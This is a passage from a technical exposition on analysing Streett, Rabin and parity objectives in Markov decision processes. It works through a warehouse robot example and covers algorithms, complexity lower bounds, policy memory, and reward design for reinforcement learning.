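6. If the list is not empty, return to step 2. If it is empty, compute the states that can reach the recorded components with probability one.

Every component the algorithm records is good, because it has passed the check in step 2. The algorithm also misses no good end component. Suppose $Y$ is a good end component inside $X$, and $X$ has no state of $U_i$. Then $Y$ has no state of $U_i$ either, and since it is good, it has no state of $L_i$, so the states that step 4 deletes first are all outside $Y$. The actions of $Y$ never lead out of $Y$, so step 4 keeps all of $Y$'s states and actions. Since $Y$ is an end component, it lies inside one of the maximal end components that step 5 produces. The same reasoning applies in every later round, so $Y$ ends up inside a recorded component.

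The recorded components can represent all the good ones because the union of two overlapping good end components is also a good end component. The union is an end component because the two share a state. If the union contains a state of $L_i$, so does one of the two components. That component must also contain a state of $U_i$, so the union is good.

Under a Rabin objective, two overlapping end components may each be accepting while their union is not. Suppose the robot must visit the dock infinitely often and the shelf only finitely often, or the other way round. The Rabin pairs are $(\{D\},\{S\})$ and $(\{S\},\{D\})$. The end components on {D, A} and {A, S} each satisfy one pair, but their union satisfies neither. An algorithm can still handle each pair $(L_i, U_i)$ separately by deleting the states of $U_i$, decomposing the rest and looking for components that contain a state of $L_i$.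 This takes one decomposition per pair.

The Streett algorithm stops because each visit to step 4 deletes at least one state. The number of pairs also limits the number of rounds, because once pair $i$ fails in a component, the algorithm deletes all of that component's states in $L_i$, so the same pair can't fail again in any of the remaining pieces.

### The robot's answer

The robot's four Streett pairs require it, in this order, to avoid P, keep visiting D, keep visiting S and eventually stop visiting M. The list starts with {D, A, S, M} and {P}. In {P}, the first pair fails, and deleting P leaves nothing. In {D, A, S, M}, the second and third pairs hold because the component contains D and S. The fourth pair fails because the component contains M and the pair's $U$ is empty. The algorithm therefore deletes M and the action "reset", which leads to M.

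The remaining places D, A and S still form a single end component, with "go" and "stay" at the dock, "to dock" and "long way" at the junction, and "back" and "idle" at the shelf. All four pairs now hold, so {D, A, S} is good. The robot gets from M to A in one step, but it can't leave P, so every state except P is winning. A single policy can meet all four requirements with probability one from the dock.

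A small change to the model can reverse this answer. Suppose the long way passes a faulty gate, which diverts the robot to the override station with probability 0.001. When the algorithm deletes M, it must now delete the long way too. That leaves {D, A} and {S} as separate end components, since the robot can return from the shelf but can't get there again. The third pair fails in {D, A} and the second fails in {S}, so no good end component remains and no state is winning. If the robot keeps taking the long way, the gate diverts it infinitely often with probability one. If it keeps taking the shortcut, it ends up in the pit. If it eventually takes neither route, it stops visiting the shelf.

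The algorithm uses only the support of each transition, the set of outcomes with probability above zero, so it gives the same answer even if the gate fails with probability one in a billion. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore assume without loss of generality that all possible outcomes of a random step are equally likely. Lowering the success rate of the original long route from 0.9 to 0.0001 would not affect the analysis either, although the robot would then need ten thousand attempts per trip on average. An agent that learns its model from experience doesn't need exact probabilities, but overlooking a single possible outcome can invalidate the answer.

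### The cost of the analysis

Papers on the running time usually represent an MDP as a graph in which the agent chooses the outgoing edge at some vertices and chance determines it at the others. With one vertex for each state and one for each state-action pair, the warehouse has $n=15$ vertices and $m=22$ edges. The total size of all the sets in the Streett pairs is $b$, and the robot has $b=12$. For a specification with automata, $n$ and $m$ count the vertices and edges of the product MDP, and can be much larger than for the original model.

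In their paper on separating models and objectives, which first appeared in 2016, Chatterjee and colleagues showed how to analyse a Streett objective in an MDP in time

$$O\big(\min(n^2,\,m\sqrt{m\log n})+b\log n\big).$$

The 2019 paper on near-linear algorithms reduced the expected time to $\tilde O(m+b)$, where the tilde omits powers of $\log n$. This is nearly optimal, because just reading the input takes time $m+b$.

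The basic algorithm starts a new decomposition after each round of deletions, even if most of the graph is unchanged. The faster 2019 algorithm instead maintains one decomposition and updates it as edges are deleted. When a component splits, the algorithm looks through all the pieces except the largest. Each of these has at most half the vertices of the old component, so it examines each vertex this way at most about $\log_2 n$ times. The data structure is randomized, and its time bound holds only if the order of deletions doesn't depend on its random choices, so the algorithm sorts the new pieces before processing them. Chatterjee and colleagues left open whether a deterministic algorithm could be as fast.

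The hidden logarithmic factors are large. For maintaining strongly connected components in an ordinary graph, the bound is $O(m\log^4 n)$. With all constants set to one, this falls below $m\sqrt{m\log n}$ only at around $10^{11}$ edges in a sparse graph. An older method may well be faster for models of ordinary size.

### Why "or" costs more than "and"

The 2016 paper also compares policies that must meet all $k$ objectives with policies that need to meet only one. In the table, $t$ is the time to compute the maximal end components, for which the paper uses the bound $O(\min(n^2,m^{1.5}))$.

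| Objectives in an MDP | All of them | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ safety objectives | $O(m+b)$ | $O(km)$ |
| $k$ Büchi objectives | $O(t+b)$ | $O(km+t)$ |
| $k$ co-Büchi objectives | $O(t+b)$ | $O(km+t)$ |
| $k$ pairs | Streett: the 2016 bound given above | Rabin: $O(k\,t)$ |

In the first three rows, the condition in the last column is that some policy meets one particular objective on the list with probability one. A Rabin objective is more permissive because different runs of the same policy may satisfy different pairs.

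A co-Büchi objective requires the agent to visit a bad set only finitely often. To satisfy $k$ such objectives together, the agent must eventually avoid the union of their bad sets, so the algorithm can delete all the sets at once and decompose the remaining graph. If the agent needs to satisfy only one of the objectives, the algorithm needs more computation because deleting each bad set leaves a different graph to analyse.

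Chatterjee and colleagues give evidence that algorithms can't avoid this running time. For every question in the last column, they derive conditional lower bounds of $k\cdot n^{2-o(1)}$ and $m^{2-o(1)}$, which rest on different assumptions about other problems. If these assumptions hold, no algorithm can improve on the exponent 2 by any fixed amount.

The bound $k\cdot n^{2-o(1)}$ holds if no "combinatorial" algorithm multiplies two $n\times n$ Boolean matrices in time $O(n^{3-\varepsilon})$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. "Combinatorial" has no exact definition, but it excludes algebraic methods for fast matrix multiplication. Boolean matrix multiplication has a combinatorial algorithm that runs in time $O(n^{3-\varepsilon})$ for some $\varepsilon>0$ if and only if finding a triangle in an $n$-vertex graph does, possibly with a different $\varepsilon$.

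Finding a triangle in a graph can be reduced to eventually avoiding one of several bad sets. The construction uses four copies of the graph's vertices, arranged in layers, and the agent can move from a vertex in one layer to any of its neighbours in the next. From the fourth layer it returns to a starting point and chooses a vertex in the first layer again. Each vertex $v$ has a bad set containing every vertex in the first and fourth layers except the copies of $v$. An agent that eventually avoids this set must keep travelling from $v$ to $v$ in three moves, which is possible exactly when $v$ lies on a triangle. There are as many bad sets as vertices in the original graph, so an algorithm that took time $k\cdot n^{2-\varepsilon}$ would find triangles in time $O(n^{3-\varepsilon})$.

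The bound $m^{2-o(1)}$ uses the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of $N$ zero-one vectors, the problem is to decide whether some vector $a$ in the first list and some $b$ in the second have no position where both contain a one. In the corresponding model, the agent chooses $a$. The environment then randomly picks a position where $a$ has a one, followed by a vector from the second list with a one in the same position, and the agent chooses again. A dummy outcome covers cases with nothing to pick. The agent can ensure with probability one that a particular $b$ is visited only finitely often exactly when some $a$ is orthogonal to it. With $d$ positions per vector, the model has about $Nd$ edges, so an $O(m^{2-\varepsilon})$-time algorithm would find orthogonal vectors much faster than comparing all pairs.

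This construction depends on chance. In an ordinary graph, the agent would also choose the position and the second vector, so it could easily avoid $b$. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the corresponding question for ordinary graphs, where each bad set contains one vertex, takes only linear time.

### What the refutations of October 2026 changed

The bound $m^{2-o(1)}$ in the 2016 paper assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns $k$-SAT. The $k$-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables makes a given formula true. The formula joins clauses by "and", and each clause joins at most $k$ variables or negated variables by "or". SETH is the hypothesis that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$.

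In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic did so independently in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for any fixed $k$, as a polynomial times

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Fortnow also points out that refuting a hypothesis doesn't refute its consequences. The refutation also doesn't make any practical formula easier to solve. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

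The algorithms for Streett objectives never depended on SETH. For Rabin objectives and the other "or" questions, the quadratic bound still holds if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, because the construction starts from orthogonal vectors. The conjecture states that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a constant $c$ such that no algorithm solves the problem for $N$ vectors of dimension $c\log N$ in time $N^{2-\varepsilon}$. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that the conjecture remains open and that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up orthogonal vectors. The best known algorithm takes time $N^{2-1/O(\log c)}$, so its saving in the exponent shrinks as $c$ grows. Similarly, *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) notes that lower bounds for attention, a central computation in language models,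 were originally stated under SETH but also follow directly from the orthogonal vectors hypothesis.

The evidence for the conjecture has nevertheless weakened. Besides SETH, it has lost a second source of support for vectors of moderately large dimension, the hyperclique hypothesis. This hypothesis said that exhaustive search is essentially optimal for finding certain dense patterns in hypergraphs. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted it with an algebraic algorithm found almost entirely by AI. Fischer also lists other central hardness hypotheses that algebraic algorithms refuted within weeks.

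A weaker satisfiability hypothesis still supports the bound. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it remains open whether an algorithm can decide the satisfiability of formulas with clauses of unlimited length in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ times a polynomial in the number of clauses. The standard reduction to orthogonal vectors splits the variables into two halves. Each assignment to one half becomes a vector whose entry for each clause is zero if the assignment satisfies that clause and one otherwise. Two vectors are orthogonal exactly when the two half-assignments together satisfy every clause.

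*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) illustrates the encoding with the formula $(x_1 \lor y_1) \land (y_2 \lor \neg x_1) \land (x_2 \lor \neg y_1)$. Setting $x_1$ to false and $x_2$ to true gives $(1,0,0)$, because only the first clause remains unsatisfied. Setting $y_1$ to true and $y_2$ to false gives $(0,1,1)$. The vectors are orthogonal, so the combined assignment satisfies the formula. In general, each list has $N=2^{n/2}$ vectors. An algorithm that answered the "or" questions in time $O(m^{2-\varepsilon})$ would therefore solve satisfiability in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)n}$ times a polynomial in the number of clauses, which would refute the open hypothesis.

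Chukhin also gives some unconditional evidence, proving that circuits of any fixed depth need at least $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates for two lists whose dimension is a suitable power of $\log N$. But such circuits are a much weaker model than general algorithms. Because related hypotheses have been refuted so quickly, the bound $m^{2-o(1)}$ is best regarded as provisional.

The bound from Boolean matrix multiplication rests on a different assumption, and Chatterjee and colleagues knew of no relation between it and SETH. The best combinatorial algorithm, given in *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in $n^3/2^{\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$ Time* (Cui, Liu and Woodruff, 2026), improves on $n^3$ by less than any fixed power of $n$, which is consistent with the assumption. Algebraic algorithms are much faster. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports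 that OpenAI brought the exponent down to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that this is optimal. The lower bound of $k\cdot n^{2-o(1)}$ therefore leaves open whether an algebraic method could analyse Rabin objectives faster.

### Places to visit only once

A conjunction of reachability objectives is hard to analyze, as when a robot must visit each of $k$ places at least once, in any order. Chatterjee and colleagues list this problem as NP-complete in ordinary graphs and PSPACE-complete in MDPs. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. If the robot had to visit each place infinitely often instead, the analysis would need little more than one decomposition into maximal end components.

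The difficulty comes from choices that the agent can't undo. Inside an end component, every place stays accessible, so the agent can visit them one after another. Outside, going through a one-way door into one room may cut the agent off from another room, and the best choice may depend on which places it has already visited.

It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a statement such as "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$ that makes all these clauses true" holds. One can turn such a statement into a corridor of one-way doors, with a "true" room and a "false" room for each variable. The robot chooses the room for each "there is" variable, and a coin toss chooses it for each "for every" variable. Each clause becomes a target consisting of the rooms that make it true. Every sequence of coin tosses has positive probability, so the robot can visit all the targets with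 probability one only if it can respond successfully to every sequence, which is possible exactly when the statement is true. If the corridor led back to its start, the robot could use the "true" room on one round and the "false" room on the next, and the problem would no longer be hard.

Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can explore one order of first visits at a time, and no order has more than $k$ entries. In practice, a designer can add a checklist to the product MDP and use a single Büchi objective to require that the list be complete. The checklist multiplies the number of states by up to $2^k$, which is 1,024 for ten errands and over a billion for thirty. The robot also has to keep the checklist in memory, since at the same junction it may need to turn one way before an errand and the other way after it.

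## Memory and randomisation in policies that meet every objective

Some policy meets all four of the robot's requirements with probability one, but the end-component analysis doesn't show how simple that policy can be. The simplest policies are deterministic and memoryless, with one fixed action for each state. No such policy works for the robot, because every trip between dock and shelf passes through the junction, and a fixed choice there can serve only one of the two. Suppose the robot always chooses "go" at the dock and "back" at the shelf:

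| Fixed action at A | Places that recur | Requirements that fail |
|---|---|---|
| to dock | D, A | S infinitely often |
| long way | A, S | D infinitely often |
| shortcut | P | never P, D infinitely often, S infinitely often |
| reset | A, M | D infinitely often, S infinitely often, M only finitely often |

Each requirement holds in at least one row, so the robot can meet any one of them without memory or randomness. The same is true of a single parity objective in any MDP. In an end component that is good for the objective, the largest priority is even. The agent can head for a state with that priority by always choosing an action that may bring it a step closer, and no state on the way has a larger priority. With several objectives, the target states may differ, and reaching them can require different actions in the same state.

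### One bit or one coin

One remedy is a single bit of memory that records whether the robot last visited the dock or the shelf. At the junction, the robot takes the long way if it came from the dock and returns to the dock if it came from the shelf. A round trip takes 4.1 steps on average.

The other remedy is for the robot to choose at random between "to dock" and "long way" at each visit to the junction, with probability one half each. It then reaches the dock with probability 0.5, reaches the shelf with probability 0.45 and otherwise tries again. It visits both places infinitely often with probability one, but it often returns to the place it has just left, so getting from the dock to the shelf and back takes 8.2 steps on average. Any fixed probabilities work as long as both are positive, so a small error in them does no harm here.

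The coin works in general. If an agent can meet a Streett objective with probability one, it can do so with a randomised memoryless policy. The policy uses the good components that the Streett algorithm records, which never overlap:

- In a state of a recorded component, choose uniformly among the component's actions.
- In any other winning state, choose uniformly among the actions that never lead to a losing state.

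An agent outside the recorded components follows the second rule and enters one of them with probability one, by the argument for reaching a set. Once inside a component $X$, it never leaves and can always reach every state of $X$. By the same argument, it visits every state of $X$ infinitely often with probability one. Since $X$ is good, every Streett pair then holds.

*Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) proves the corresponding result for two parity objectives inside an end component. A policy with memory might settle in different smaller components on different runs, but the agent can pick one of these and go there on every run.

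If the specification includes automata, this policy is memoryless on the product MDP, so in the warehouse itself the robot must remember the automaton's state. Sometimes that memory is all it needs, as with the delivery automaton, whose two states determine which way the robot should turn at the junction.

### Taking turns without a coin

A deterministic policy can visit a list of target states in rotation. For each parity objective, the designer picks as a target a state of $X$ with the largest priority in $X$, which is even. The policy stores the current target, takes a shortest route to it, and switches to the next target on the list when it arrives. With $N$ parity objectives, it needs at most $N$ memory values in addition to any automaton state. For a general Streett objective, the list has one state of $U_i$ for each pair whose $L_i$ occurs in $X$. The robot has two targets, D and S,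 so it needs one bit of memory.

Some models need all $N$ memory values. If a junction leads to $N$ side rooms and the agent must keep visiting all of them, a deterministic policy must choose $N$ different actions at the same junction, and each needs its own memory value. A randomised policy needs no memory there, but it is slower. With 30 rooms, visiting every room takes 30 trips in rotation and about 120 trips on average if the agent chooses uniformly at random. *Trading Memory for Randomness* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2004) studies this trade-off.

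Randomisation can also weaken the guarantee. If the long way never failed, the one-bit policy would meet all four requirements on every possible run and reach the shelf every four steps. The coin policy would meet them only with probability one, because the coin could come up "to dock" every time.

### Policies built separately

The coin toss at the junction in effect selects between two policies, one that heads for the dock and one that heads for the shelf. Avni and colleagues develop this idea into a method where each requirement has its own policy, designed without knowledge of the other requirements. At each step, a scheduler selects the policy that makes the next move, without using any information about the graph or the requirements. A designer can then add or replace one requirement without recomputing a policy for the whole list.

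Alternating between the policies at each step can fail. Suppose a dock policy and a shelf policy take turns, and both choose "go" at the dock and "back" at the shelf. If the dock policy moves first, from the dock, the shelf policy acts next at the junction and sends the robot to the shelf. The dock policy brings it back to the junction, where the shelf policy acts again. The robot shuttles between junction and shelf until the long way fails for the first time. The failure takes one step, so from then on the dock policy always acts at the junction, and the robot shuttles between dock and junction forever.

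Avni and colleagues describe a coffee-serving robot that steps back and forth between the two middle positions of a corridor and never reaches either end. Letting each policy make three moves in a row would solve the problem in that corridor, but Avni and colleagues prove that every deterministic scheduler fails for some graph and some pair of policies. In their proof, each policy proposes to wait at exactly the steps where the scheduler will select it and to move towards its target at all other steps. The scheduler therefore never selects a move, although each policy would reach its target if it acted alone.

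A random scheduler avoids this problem if, at every step and regardless of history, it selects each policy with probability above some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. But it can still fail if the policies have unlimited memory. Avni and colleagues show this with policies that wait beside their targets for increasingly long periods. In a warehouse version, suppose the shelf policy keeps the robot at the dock and sends it to the shelf at step $t$ only if it has been at the dock for the last $2\log_2 t$ steps. If anything moves the robot away too early, the policy returns it to the dock and restarts the wait. On its own, the policy visits the shelf infinitely often, because an uninterrupted wait eventually exceeds the slowly growing threshold.

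Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between this policy and the dock policy, which always chooses "go" at the dock. The robot stays for the required time only if every toss during the wait selects the shelf policy, which has probability at most $2^{-2\log_2 t}=1/t^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum over all $t$, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, the robot almost surely completes only finitely many waits and eventually stops visiting the shelf.

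For Büchi objectives, Avni and colleagues rule this out by requiring a bound $L$ on the expected time to the target that holds after every history. A finite-memory policy that can reach its target from every situation has such a bound. A policy with this bound reaches its target within $2L$ steps with probability at least one half if it runs uninterrupted. The scheduler selects it $2L$ times in a row with probability at least $\varepsilon^{2L}$, so the target is reached infinitely often with probability one.

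Co-Büchi objectives need more coordination because the policies must agree on a place to settle. Suppose one objective requires the coffee robot to eventually stay at the left end, and the other allows either end, but the policy for it heads right. Staying at the left end would satisfy both objectives, but under random scheduling the robot keeps wandering through the middle. Avni and colleagues therefore have each policy guess a route that ends in a repeating cycle without bad states, and draw a new one at random whenever another policy's move doesn't fit it. With probability one, all the guesses eventually agree.

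A single simple cycle may not be enough to meet a general parity objective. For example, a robot that must patrol both ends of a corridor passes the middle in both directions, so it leaves the same position by different exits. Each participant's policy therefore stores a guessed memoryless policy for every participant, including its own, and draws new guesses when a participant's move contradicts the policy guessed for that participant.

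| Objectives | What each policy does | What it must observe, besides the path |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | reaches its target within a bounded expected time | nothing |
| co-Büchi | guesses a shared route and cycle | whether the scheduler selected it |
| parity | guesses a memoryless policy for each participant | which policy the scheduler selected |

With only two parity policies, each can infer the scheduler's choice from the move, so neither needs an extra signal. Safety requirements always need communication because a single bad move violates them. At each step, the other policies send the selected one the sets of moves they classify as safe, and it chooses a move that is in every set.

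These results are for graphs without random outcomes. The argument for Büchi objectives carries over to an MDP if the bound $L$ still holds, but the guessing schemes would have to distinguish another policy's move from a random outcome. Avni and colleagues don't prove that policies need to observe this much in general, and they expect the time until the guesses agree to be exponential in the size of the system. Computing one policy for the whole list, when the designer can do it, will usually give a much faster robot.

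### One objective on every run, the others with probability one

Some requirements may be important enough that they should hold on every possible run, rather than only with probability one. Suppose the warehouse operator wants regular evidence that the robot is still working, and so requires it to keep visiting either the shelf or the override station on every possible run. The four original requirements, including the rule that visits to the override station eventually stop, still need to hold only with probability one.

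The robot can achieve this by trying the long way up to $i$ times on its $i$-th trip from the dock. If every attempt fails, it chooses "reset", visits the override station and returns to the dock. On every run, each trip therefore includes the shelf or the override station. The $i$-th trip needs the override station with probability $10^{-i}$, and these probabilities add up to 1/9. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the robot almost surely uses the station only finitely often, so all but finitely many of its trips reach the shelf. With probability 0.89 it never uses the station.

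No finite-memory policy can do this. With finite memory, the robot almost surely settles into a set of recurring combinations of place and memory value. These must include one at the dock and none at the override station. But after any visit to the dock, the long way may fail at every later attempt, and then the robot never again visits the shelf or the override station, so the operator gets no more signs of life. Such a run has probability zero, but the operator's requirement covers it too.

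Berthon and colleagues analyse such combinations for two parity objectives, the first of which must hold surely and the second almost surely. Their method relies on ultra-good end components, in which the agent can do both of the following from every state without leaving the component:

1. It can meet the first objective surely and, with probability one, reach a state whose priority for that objective is even and larger than every odd priority in the component.
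2. It can meet both objectives almost surely.

The agent may use a different policy for each of the two objectives. In round $i$ it follows the second policy for long enough to visit a suitable high-priority state with probability at least $1-2^{-i}$. If it doesn't reach such a state, it follows the first policy until it reaches one, and then starts the next round. The first objective holds on every run. With probability one the agent eventually stops switching to the first policy, so the second objective holds with probability one.

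In the warehouse, {D, A, S, M} is ultra-good if we replace the second objective with the robot's four original requirements. "Reset" guarantees a sign of life, and the one-bit policy meets every requirement almost surely. The smaller component {D, A, S} was good enough for the original requirements, but it isn't ultra-good because it lacks the override station. The robot needs access to that station to guarantee a sign of life, even though it must eventually stop visiting it.

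Berthon and colleagues prove that an agent has a policy that meets one objective surely and another almost surely exactly when it can meet the first surely while reaching an ultra-good end component with probability one. The method extends to any number of sure and almost-sure objectives, because those of each kind can be merged into a single objective on a larger MDP.

With the combination, almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction also differ again, which they don't for a single parity objective in a finite MDP. Suppose the override station keeps the robot forever once it arrives. The robot can allow $i+c$ attempts on trip $i$, so that its chance of ever using the station is at most $10^{-c}/9$. A large enough $c$ brings the probability of meeting the four original requirements as close to one as desired. The probability can't equal one, because if every attempt fails, the robot must give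 up after finitely many steps, and it reaches that point with positive probability. Berthon and colleagues handle such cases with a weaker notion, the very-good end component, which the agent may leave to meet the first objective surely.

### Parity games in polynomial time

Probabilities don't matter for a sure objective, so the random outcomes can be treated as an opponent's choices. Berthon and colleagues find that the combined problem is therefore at least as hard as solving parity games, in which an agent and an opponent move on a graph without chance and the agent must meet one parity objective. They also show that the combined problem, like parity games, is in both NP and coNP, so "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs that an algorithm can check quickly. In 2017, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games.

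In November 2025, *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) announced an algorithm that solves parity games with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges in time $O(n^2(n+m))$. No confirmation or refutation seems to have been published, but whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time no longer depends on that algorithm. In October 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed quasipolynomial algorithms, which are only slightly slower than polynomial ones, for a family of games that includes parity games, mean-payoff games and stochastic games. In November 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal play in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information.

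That algorithm can also solve parity games in polynomial time. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou) shows how to turn any stochastic parity game, in polynomial time, into a simple stochastic game, where one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. The algorithm applies to simple stochastic games because they are zero-sum and have perfect information, and an ordinary parity game is a stochastic one without random moves. The combined problem is at least as hard as solving parity games, but this no longer suggests that it is intractable.

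The problem is harder if an opponent controls some moves and chance controls others. Chatterjee and Piterman proved that deciding whether an agent can meet both a sure and an almost-sure parity objective in such games is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm would imply that P equals NP. Doyen and Guha give an algorithm for these games that also constructs a policy, which a designer needs as well as a yes-or-no answer.

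### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the robot has always been able to observe its location. In a partially observable MDP, several states may produce the same observation, and the agent's policy can use only past observations and actions. The policy may then need unlimited memory, even for a requirement that has to hold only with probability one.

Suppose the robot can't see whether the long way has brought it to the shelf, and trying again once it is there has no effect. If it presses a "pick up" button at the shelf, it gets an item and returns to the junction. If it presses the button at the junction, it goes to the override station. The robot must pick up items infinitely often and use the override station only finitely often. It can do so with probability one by trying the long way $i$ times before the $i$-th press, since that press is then a mistake with probability $10^{-i}$,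 and these probabilities have a finite sum. A finite-memory policy can't succeed, because if it keeps pressing the button, the chance of a mistake doesn't shrink towards zero and the robot keeps returning to the override station.

Chatterjee, Chmelík and Tracol studied whether some policy meets a parity objective with probability one in this setting. This question is undecidable if policies may use unlimited memory, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model. They proved that it is decidable and EXPTIME-complete if policies must have finite memory. Deciding it therefore provably takes exponential time in the worst case, and a policy may need exponentially many memory values. Any physical controller has finite memory, so the decidable version is usually the relevant one. For the robot with the button, no finite-memory policy succeeds, although a policy with an unbounded counter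 would.

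## Turning the objectives into rewards

An agent that knows the table of the MDP can find the good end components and compute a policy from them. An agent that starts without the table usually learns from a reward instead. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After a step to $s'$ with reward $r$, it makes the update

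$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1. Over time the agent increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimates. Such methods are model-free, meaning that they never estimate the transition probabilities.

The update needs a reward after every step, but whether a run satisfies a parity condition depends on the entire infinite run. The designer needs a rule that assigns rewards at each step so that any policy that maximizes reward also meets the objective. The rule may depend on the specification but not on the transition probabilities, since nobody knows them in advance.

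### A reward that leads into the pit

For the requirement to visit the shelf infinitely often, an obvious rule is to pay 1 for each arrival at S from A. Let $V_{\text{long}}$ be the expected discounted reward from A if the robot always takes the long way. A success pays 1 and the robot is back at A two steps later, while a failure costs one step, so

$$V_{\text{long}}=0.9\,(1+\gamma^2V_{\text{long}})+0.1\,\gamma V_{\text{long}},\qquad V_{\text{long}}=\frac{0.9}{1-0.1\gamma-0.9\gamma^2}.$$

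If the shortcut ends in the pit with probability $q$, a robot that always takes it earns

$$V_{\text{short}}=(1-q)(1+\gamma^2V_{\text{short}}),\qquad V_{\text{short}}=\frac{1-q}{1-(1-q)\gamma^2}.$$

The shortcut earns more exactly when

$$(1-q)(1-0.1\gamma-0.9\gamma^2)>0.9\,\big(1-(1-q)\gamma^2\big).$$

The terms in $\gamma^2$ cancel, which leaves

$$\gamma<\frac{0.1-q}{0.1\,(1-q)}.$$

In the warehouse, $q=0.01$, and the threshold is $10/11$, or about 0.909. With any smaller discount factor, the optimal policy takes the shortcut on every trip and ends in the pit with probability one.

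A larger discount factor solves the problem for this $q$, but the threshold equals $1-9q/(1-q)$, which tends to 1 as $q$ tends to 0. Similarly, any fixed penalty for falling into the pit is too small when $q$ is small enough. The last column gives the smallest penalty that makes the long way optimal when $\gamma=0.99$.

| Crash probability $q$ | Shortcut is optimal for $\gamma$ below | Penalty needed at $\gamma=0.99$ |
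|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.909 | none |
| 0.001 | 0.991 | 5.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9991 | 481 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999991 | about 52,800 |

For any discount factor $\gamma$ and penalty the designer fixes in advance, there is an MDP in which the policy that crashes is optimal. Kazemi and colleagues point out that most algorithms for discounted reward converge slowly and become unstable when $\gamma$ is extremely close to 1.

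Sometimes no discount factor near 1 makes the optimal policy satisfy the objective almost surely. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each completed round. A dangling wire blocks the passage between two of the rooms. The robot can avoid the wire by going the other way and retracing its steps, or try to fix it, which disables the robot with probability 1/5. If all passages are equally long, a safe round takes six passages and a round after the repair takes four. Trying the repair therefore yields an average of $0.8/4=0.2$ rounds per passage, against $1/6\approx0.17$ for the safe policy. The robot takes the risk only once, so it still prefers the repair as the discount factor gets closer to 1.

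### Why the reward needs memory

Even when $\gamma$ is large enough, the warehouse robot shuttles between junction and shelf and never returns to the dock. The designer could add a reward of $w$ for each arrival at D from A. Shuttling between dock and junction would then earn $w$ every 2 steps, while shuttling between junction and shelf earns 1 every 2.11 steps on average. A full round would earn $1+w$ in 4.11 steps on average, so its reward per step lies between those of the two shorter trips. No choice of $w$ therefore makes the full round the only optimal behaviour.

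If the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, every finite MDP has a deterministic, memoryless optimal policy under both discounted and average reward. No such policy meets the robot's four requirements, as the table of fixed actions at the junction showed. So for every reward of this kind, at least one optimal policy violates the specification. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a similar proof for average reward, using a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, the car earns the same long-run average reward as a car that never went.

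A reward machine removes this obstacle. It is a finite automaton that follows the run, and the reward for each step can depend on its current state. The agent learns on the product MDP, where a memoryless policy can use the automaton's memory. The software doesn't have to build the product beforehand, because it can update the automaton as each label arrives.

### Rewards from Rabin pairs

The first attempt at a general translation used deterministic Rabin automata. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) gave a positive reward in the states of $L$, which should recur, and a negative reward in the states of $U$, which should not. Their method trains a separate policy for each Rabin pair, then checks whether any policy succeeds by examining the strongly connected components of the resulting Markov chains. They claimed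 that if some policy meets the objective with probability one, the method finds such a policy when the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the negative reward is large enough.

In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) refuted the claim with two small examples. In the first, a robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid and can either rest or go. "Go" takes it to one of the two neighbouring cells at random. The opposite corner is forbidden, and the robot must eventually stay forever in one neighbouring cell or forever in the other. It can succeed with probability one by going once and then resting wherever it lands.

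But the objective has one Rabin pair for each of the two cells, and each pair's reward function rewards the robot for only that cell. A robot that lands in the other cell moves on and risks entering the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, each of the two trained policies succeeds with probability only 2/3. The method fails because it chooses the pair before the robot lands.

The second example has a single Büchi objective. A safe action meets it with probability one. A risky action meets it only with probability $p$, but when it does, it reaches the target more often. The risky action earns the higher average reward whenever $p>1/2$. As in the office example, the reward measures how often the target is reached, while the objective requires only that it be reached infinitely often.

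### Ending the run at random

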